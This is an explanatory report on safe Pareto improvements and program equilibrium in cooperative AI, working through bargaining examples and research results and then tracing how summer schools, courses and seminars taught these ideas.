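The parliaments could instead order both commissions to yield, which gives each country 1. This is a Pareto improvement on war, but not on an outcome in which Aliceland gets 2. Aliceland will refuse if it expects Bobbesia to back down, and it may pretend to expect this to get a better offer. Whether an agreement is an ordinary Pareto improvement therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the parties can't settle. An SPI improves on, or at least matches, every outcome the delegates might have reached.

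This safety requirement rules out some deals that would be better for both sides on average. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the delegates may reach a payoff of 4 for one side and 0 for the other, when 3 each is also possible. If they always reach such an outcome and each side is equally likely to get the 4, both average 2, so a fixed deal at 3 each would be much better. No SPI can achieve this, because the side that would have got 4 must still get at least 4, which leaves nothing more for the other. SPIs help when bargaining breaks down, but they can't correct a lopsided deal that is already efficient.

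Unlike an SPI, a program equilibrium doesn't have to improve on anything. Mutual defection, for example, can be a program equilibrium. But an SPI is not necessarily an equilibrium. If Bobbesia's commission gave up its army unconditionally, Aliceland could get 5 by keeping its own.

Program games can supply the missing condition. Each parliament submits a program with instructions to play the game without armies if the other program is identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that submits a different program then gets at most 0, by yielding with an army of its own. Every outcome of the game without armies gives it at least 0, so it can't gain by switching.

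Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can carry out any SPI in a program equilibrium, provided that the delegates' usual play gives each principal at least the minimum payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their proof uses text matching, but they note that other methods would work, including Oesterheld's simulation-based program. Unlike the usual programs, the programs in their setting can contain an instruction simply to play a given game well, and the principal doesn't need to know how the delegate will do so.

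### Disagreement over which SPI to adopt

Many games have more than one SPI, and the parties may prefer different ones. Suppose the commissions had another peaceful way to demand the desert, and that Aliceland would get the desert if both used it. Aliceland would prefer an SPI built on that option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that this bargaining problem is real, but answer that a party can accept whatever SPI the other side wants, as long as it leaves no further safe improvement possible, and will often still gain. But if the other side knows that a party will do this, it has an incentive to claim most of the benefit.

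DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require one side to give way. Their programs renegotiate when the original demands clash:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs.
2. If the result is inefficient, each program lists the alternatives it would accept, all of them at least as good for both sides as the default. The list can depend on the other side's program.
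3. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the default result stands.

In the meeting example, the defaults lead to no meeting. If one program would accept slots 1 and 3 and the other slots 2 and 3, the two people meet in slot 3, and each gets 1 instead of 0.

Unlike the original SPI theory, this version assumes that players have beliefs about what the others will submit and choose what seems best given those beliefs, which may be wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player has no reason to refuse to renegotiate up to a payoff called the Pareto meet minimum. This is the lowest payoff the player gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, it is 1 for each person. A player who adds the right outcomes to its list gives the other side nothing beyond that side's own minimum or what it would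 have got anyway, so the other side has little reason to bargain harder in response. The proof has to assume that players are certain of this.

They also prove that players are not guaranteed more than this minimum, because in any game where interests partly conflict, some beliefs lead players to do no better. Two assistants might therefore settle for slot 3, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each person 2 on average. In some games the minimum is very low. In the full Demand Game, it is efficient for one country to invade an unarmed neighbor, because no other outcome gives the invader 5, so the minimum for each country is −5, which is worse than war.

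### Effects on how delegates bargain

If a clash becomes less harmful, a party may demand more. Suppose both commissions in the Demand Game would have yielded, giving each country 1. If Aliceland's commission now demands the desert because it knows there will be no war, Bobbesia gets 0 instead of 1, so the change was not safe. This is what insurers call moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are insured.

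One answer is to take part only if the other side's demands are the same as if you had stayed out. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research plan. It may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. In that case, the prospect of an SPI has already raised its demand. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out, but researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

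The answer could affect when designers should give an agent a surrogate goal. If the agent has the goal before it decides what to demand, it cares about the threats it may provoke and has a reason to be careful. If the demands come first, whoever sets them knows that the threats will target something harmless, and may be less careful as a result.

DiGiovanni also criticizes the renegotiation results he helped to prove. He thinks the main algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The results also assume that the parties commit simultaneously and can verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. The case that SPIs benefit parties who adopt them without changing their demands is therefore clearer than the case that each party will choose to adopt one.

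### Commitments that others can check

An SPI like the one in the Demand Game also requires proof that a commission treats a peaceful clash as if it were a war. Inspecting software may provide this proof, but nobody can inspect a politician's mind that way. The ability to make binding commitments can also make conflict worse. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same.

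Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that use only promises others can check afterwards from the players' actions. The simplest such promise is not to take a certain action. In one example, Alice, a lawyer, negotiates a contract with Bob. He expects her to hide loopholes in it, so he insists on a simple contract that is worse for them both. If she can credibly promise not to use loopholes, he no longer needs to insist on the simple contract.

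Another method uses a token game. The players first promise what they will really do after each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute over a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
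|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the games are isomorphic and the countries should play them alike. No payoff falls, and most rise. The countries reach the new payoffs by drawing lots between real outcomes. To get payoffs of 5 and 2, they use two outcomes in which both claim the whole route, one by navy and the other by announcement. The first outcome gives them 8 and −1, the second gives them −1 and 8, and they choose the first with probability two thirds.

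Such promises can be demanding. In the last row, the countries get −4 each by tossing a coin to decide whether to share the route or go to war. Anyone can see whether they keep the promise, but if the coin lands on war, both would rather break it. Concern for their reputations, or some outside authority, would have to make them go to war anyway.

### How often SPIs exist

Finding an SPI in practice depends on what the players can promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games by letting players destroy money, pay each other, and sell a bet to an outsider. Even destroying money can help, because sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff also gives the other too much for the new game to match the old one, and destroying the excess restores the match.

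In this game of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare, and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The outside bet uses a token version of the game. If both choose "dare" in it, they really play one of the outcomes worth 6 but together pay 24 to whoever holds the bet, so each still ends up with −9. They therefore have the same reason as before to avoid a clash. The gain comes from selling the bet beforehand. If the buyer expects each player to dare one time in six, both will dare one time in 36, and the bet is worth 24/36, or two thirds. At that price, the players' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. The buyer takes an ordinary risk and must have no way to influence the play.

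To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs far more often than the earlier methods, and with larger gains. Destroying money also helped, but less. A broader rule for removing bad actions raised the share of games with an SPI by 11% to 53% in relative terms, depending on the method.

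These games had independent random payoffs, so the results compare the methods but don't show how often real negotiations would have an SPI. Payments tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because the players can divide the gains in more ways. The original method of changing the delegates' goals tended to cause less of this disagreement, but it produced fewer SPIs and requires the commitments that are hardest to verify.

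## FOCAL lectures at the summer schools and what participants did with the ideas

The Cooperative AI Foundation has held a summer school every year since 2023, where students and early-career researchers spend several days on lectures, posters and group work. Conitzer or Oesterheld lectured at at least three of the four schools, so newcomers were more likely at the schools than at the NeurIPS workshops to hear about program equilibrium and SPIs from people who work on them.

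| School | Participants | Speakers from FOCAL | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No figure given | Conitzer and Oesterheld | Conitzer: "Foundations of Cooperative AI". Oesterheld: no title given |
| 2024, Santa Cruz | No figure given | None listed | |
| 2025, Marlow | Over 65 | Conitzer | Cooperation among people and among AI agents |
| 2026, Toronto | 45 | Oesterheld, by then listed at Redwood Research | Equilibrium selection |

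### Who lectured in which year

The Cooperative AI Foundation's web page for the first school gives inconsistent years. It has a notice that applications for the 2023 school have closed, but the schedule lists Conitzer's talk on 20 June 2024 and Oesterheld's on the next day.

The recordings suggest that the schedule is from 2023. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists Conitzer's lecture "Foundations of Cooperative AI" under the 2023 school. Class Central's *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games* gives the same year for a lecture by Jakob Foerster, who is on the schedule for the same day as Oesterheld. Gillian Hadfield, whose lecture is dated 2024 in Class Central's *Normative Intelligence*, isn't on the schedule. The June dates are probably left over from a template, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* and *Summer School 2026* also give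 19 to 23 June, although those schools took place in July and August.

Conitzer's lecture had the same title as his 2023 paper with Oesterheld. That paper covers program games, so he may well have discussed agents that read each other's code. Oesterheld could have spoken about program equilibrium, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) or something else. Jesse Clifton, who later wrote about SPIs with DiGiovanni, was also on the schedule.

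The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2024* lists seven speakers, and neither Conitzer nor Oesterheld is among them. This doesn't quite rule out a talk by someone from FOCAL, because the page's schedule is blank and, in 2023, Oesterheld was on the schedule but not among the eight speakers profiled. The foundation also had a reason not to invite the same lecturers again, since it promised new topics for 2024 and referred applicants to the 2023 recordings.

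Conitzer returned in 2025, when the school met in Marlow, west of London. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), he lectured on how cooperation among AI agents can differ from cooperation among people. Program equilibrium would fit that subject, but the foundation's summary of the lecture doesn't use the term. Kate Larson, his co-organizer from 2020, lectured on whether groups of self-interested agents will stay together. None of the talks in the foundation's account seems to have been about SPIs.

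The Toronto school of August 2026 came closer to the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Oesterheld spoke about equilibrium selection and recommended two research directions. The first was to design safe interventions that improve outcomes without anyone having to predict which equilibrium the agents will choose. SPIs do this, so at least these participants heard one of the idea's inventors explain it. The second was to make language models better at reasoning about fair bargaining, ethics and equilibrium selection, partly by building better tests of such reasoning.

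The recap does not list Conitzer as a speaker and gives Oesterheld's affiliation as Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Oesterheld was still FOCAL's assistant director when Filan interviewed him for AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, released in February 2026. He may have kept a role at the lab, but nobody spoke in Toronto under its name.

### Office hours, projects and a change of audience

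Lectures are only a small part of these schools. In 2025 every speaker also held office hours, which were open conversations in small groups. Participants had one-on-one meetings, showed posters and gave very short talks about their own research. They also worked in teams on practical problems, such as evaluating whether an AI agent has the properties that matter for cooperation. A participant could have asked Conitzer directly about program equilibrium, but there is no public record of such conversations.

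The organizers also used Pol.is, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Participants broadly agreed that AI systems should be "cautiously cooperative" and not too trusting. They disagreed about whether AI systems will need explicit rules on when to cooperate.

The foundation puts the lectures on YouTube, but the schools have had far more applicants than places. In 2025 the foundation offered students and early-career professionals a "firm grounding" in the field. But in 2026 it described the school as an advanced program for people already working in or studying cooperative AI. Applicants had to submit something they had written on the subject in the past two years, such as a published paper or a thoughtful blog post. The foundation advised people with nothing to submit to start with its online course.

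The 2026 school also gave more time to projects, which took up the second half of the week. Cecilia Tilli ran a workshop on how a project is meant to lead to real-world results, and Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, taught a session on research methods. The teams then looked for weaknesses in their proposals.

Participants chosen this way are better prepared to work on something as technical as SPIs. But it is harder to tell what they learned at the school, because many will have known the field's main ideas before they arrived.

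### The 2026 awards

The 2026 prizes are the best evidence that the schools pass on FOCAL's ideas. The Best Project Award went to Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri for a proposal about SPIs. They considered bargaining between two players who meet once and lack some relevant information, such as a buyer who may not know the lowest price a seller would accept. They asked whether changing what the players know could produce an SPI. This would be a new method, since most earlier work changes the players' goals, options or payoffs.

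Sauerberg also received one of two runner-up poster prizes for "Promises Made, Promises Kept", the paper on SPIs that rely on promises others can check. The school, which had 45 participants, gave two of its prizes to work on SPIs in the same week that Oesterheld lectured on the problem SPIs address.

Sauerberg already knew about SPIs when he went to Toronto. He had written the paper on his poster with Oesterheld, one of the two people who developed the theory, for a workshop in May 2025, fifteen months earlier. He had also given a public seminar on the theory. Sauerberg is a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. His biography in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* says he had been a visiting scholar at FOCAL, a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and a scholar in MATS, a program that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors. It doesn't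 mention an earlier summer school.

His teammates are a more interesting test. Agrawal's own poster was about a version of the off-switch game, which models whether an AI system will let people turn it off. Apinis presented work on how language models reason about what they can infer from their own existence. Neither subject has much to do with SPIs, so the project may have been their first work on the idea. If so, they could have learned about it from Sauerberg as easily as from Oesterheld's talk. The school would still deserve some of the credit, because it put a specialist in a team with people from other areas and gave them several days together.

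The foundation's reasons for the award don't show where the idea came from. It praised the team for drawing on concepts from across the school, but its examples were general: a framework for choosing problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, the planning method from Tilli's workshop, and the risk that research backfires. A later paper by Agrawal, Apinis or Veneri would be much stronger evidence than a proposal written in a few days.

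Like Sauerberg, Claude Formanek was a winner with an established place in the field. Formanek won the prize for best poster and had given one of the foundation's seminars on closely related work in May.

### A participant's account of 2025

Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral researcher who attended the Marlow school, published *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* two days after the school ended. Chacon-Chamorro (2025) recalls talks ranging from the formal foundations of cooperation to its social and ethical side. Conitzer's lecture fits the formal end of that range, but Chacon-Chamorro doesn't name him or mention program equilibrium or SPIs. The sessions Chacon-Chamorro highlights as inspiring were on coordination that emerges without a plan, learning among many agents under uncertainty, and groups that recover from disruption.

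These subjects are close to Chacon-Chamorro's research on how groups of AI agents withstand shocks, which was also the subject of the poster presented at Marlow. In the final challenge, Chacon-Chamorro's team proposed measuring an agent's truthfulness by the relevant information it leaves out. The blog post describes new contacts, new perspectives and a better understanding of cooperation, and a plan to use them in the same research. One post can't represent more than 65 participants, but it suggests that people who arrive with a research project may mostly take home what helps with it, especially since they hear about ten other lectures besides any given one.

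### The online course and seminars

Beginners are now more likely to start with the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course than with a summer school. *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes eight weeks of reading, exercises and discussion groups, at about five hours a week. The course requires little prior knowledge, and past participants include a software engineer and a freelance journalist. Its roughly 40 hours are enough time to cover both of FOCAL's ideas.

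Yet none of the readings or exercises listed in unit 2 or in units 4 to 8 names program equilibrium or SPIs, though several come close:

- Unit 4, *Cooperative Agents*, assigns part of the paper on normative disagreement from the 2021 NeurIPS workshop. It also asks students to think about two agents that each try to steer how the other learns, so that A models B, who models A, and so on. Oesterheld's 2018 program deals with a similar regress.
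- Unit 5, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, covers mediators and formal contracts. These can also help players out of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they need somebody outside the game to run or enforce them.
- Unit 7, *Back-fire Risks*, assigns a section on commitment and transparency from a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Program equilibrium requires both. Students also have to explain why a race to make the first commitment can end badly, which is one of the dangers that SPI researchers worry about.

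Other units are less closely related to these two ideas. Unit 2, *Mixed Motive Settings*, introduces games in which interests partly clash, and unit 6, *AI for Human Cooperation*, covers tools that help people deliberate. The assigned papers may discuss either idea in passing. For example, the course repeatedly uses *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Conitzer and Oesterheld helped write. But a student could finish the course understanding commitment problems and bargaining failures well without studying these two responses to them.

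A unit from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists a resource called "Foundations of Cooperative AI". It may be Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper or Conitzer's 2023 lecture, which share that title.

The last unit of the online course, *Prioritisation*, assigns a 45-minute recording from the 2024 summer school and asks students to draft their own research agenda. The recording is of Hammond's advice on choosing research that matters, not a FOCAL lecture.

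The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars are shorter and more specialized. The foundation lists 22 between January 2022 and November 2026, with a three-year gap after May 2022. Conitzer gave the first. Sauerberg's, in March 2026, is the only one with SPIs in its title, and no title mentions program equilibrium. In an hour, Sauerberg explained when SPIs exist, described his continuing work on making them possible in more games, and suggested open problems. His talk seems to have covered SPIs in more detail than any listed summer school lecture, and anyone could register. It was the first in a series for doctoral students whom the foundation supports, so in this case the foundation helped spread the idea by funding and promoting someone who already worked on it.

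### The Carnegie Mellon course

In the spring of 2025, FOCAL also taught a course at its own university, Carnegie Mellon. The course was called Foundations of Cooperative AI, and FOCAL describes it on its home page as "a bit broader" than the lab's research. A semester course has time for the proofs and assumptions that a summer school lecture must skip, but it is open to far fewer people than a recording on YouTube.

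Doctoral supervision has probably done the most to produce researchers in this area. Oesterheld did much of his work on both ideas as Conitzer's student. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Emanuel Tewolde, a current student of Conitzer's, among the fellows. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite work by Tewolde and others on isomorphic games, which are essential to most SPIs.

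### A course on SPIs alone

By the summer of 2026, after three summer schools, very few people were working on SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* puts the total at about 2.5 full-time researchers and adds that newcomers had no "on-ramp" to the subject. The figure combines part-time work, so the number of people involved could be higher. The center was recruiting when it published the estimate and had some reason to stress how neglected the subject was, but it is also one of the few organizations that would know. The published research suggests a similarly small group. In their 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld could point to only two other papers on SPIs, one by Oesterheld and Conitzer and one by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, which makes six authors across the three papers.

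Newcomers had a limited way into work on SPIs through MATS, where a research stream on cooperative AI had listed them among its topics. The stream's mentor called the ability to carry out SPIs one of the most important for avoiding conflict. But MATS offers competitive research placements, and nobody seems to have offered an introductory course.

The center created the SPI Fundamentals Program, which ran online from 3 to 28 August 2026 and took five to seven hours a week. DiGiovanni held office hours. The first week fell on the same dates as the Toronto summer school. The hardest readings were the first four sections of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper and the paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. By the end, participants were supposed to be able to explain how surrogate goals, delegated games and renegotiation work, and why an agent might still have reasons to refuse an SPI.

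In the last week they could study either the theory's main assumptions or how to test whether language models behave in ways that would undermine SPIs. Those who wanted more practice could spend a further paid week on a small project, such as designing a test or criticizing SPI research written by a language model.

The program required some familiarity with game theory and AI safety but not with the center's research, whereas the 2026 summer school wanted people who had already written about cooperative AI. The center planned to hire SPI researchers and encouraged people to use the program to find out whether the work suited them.
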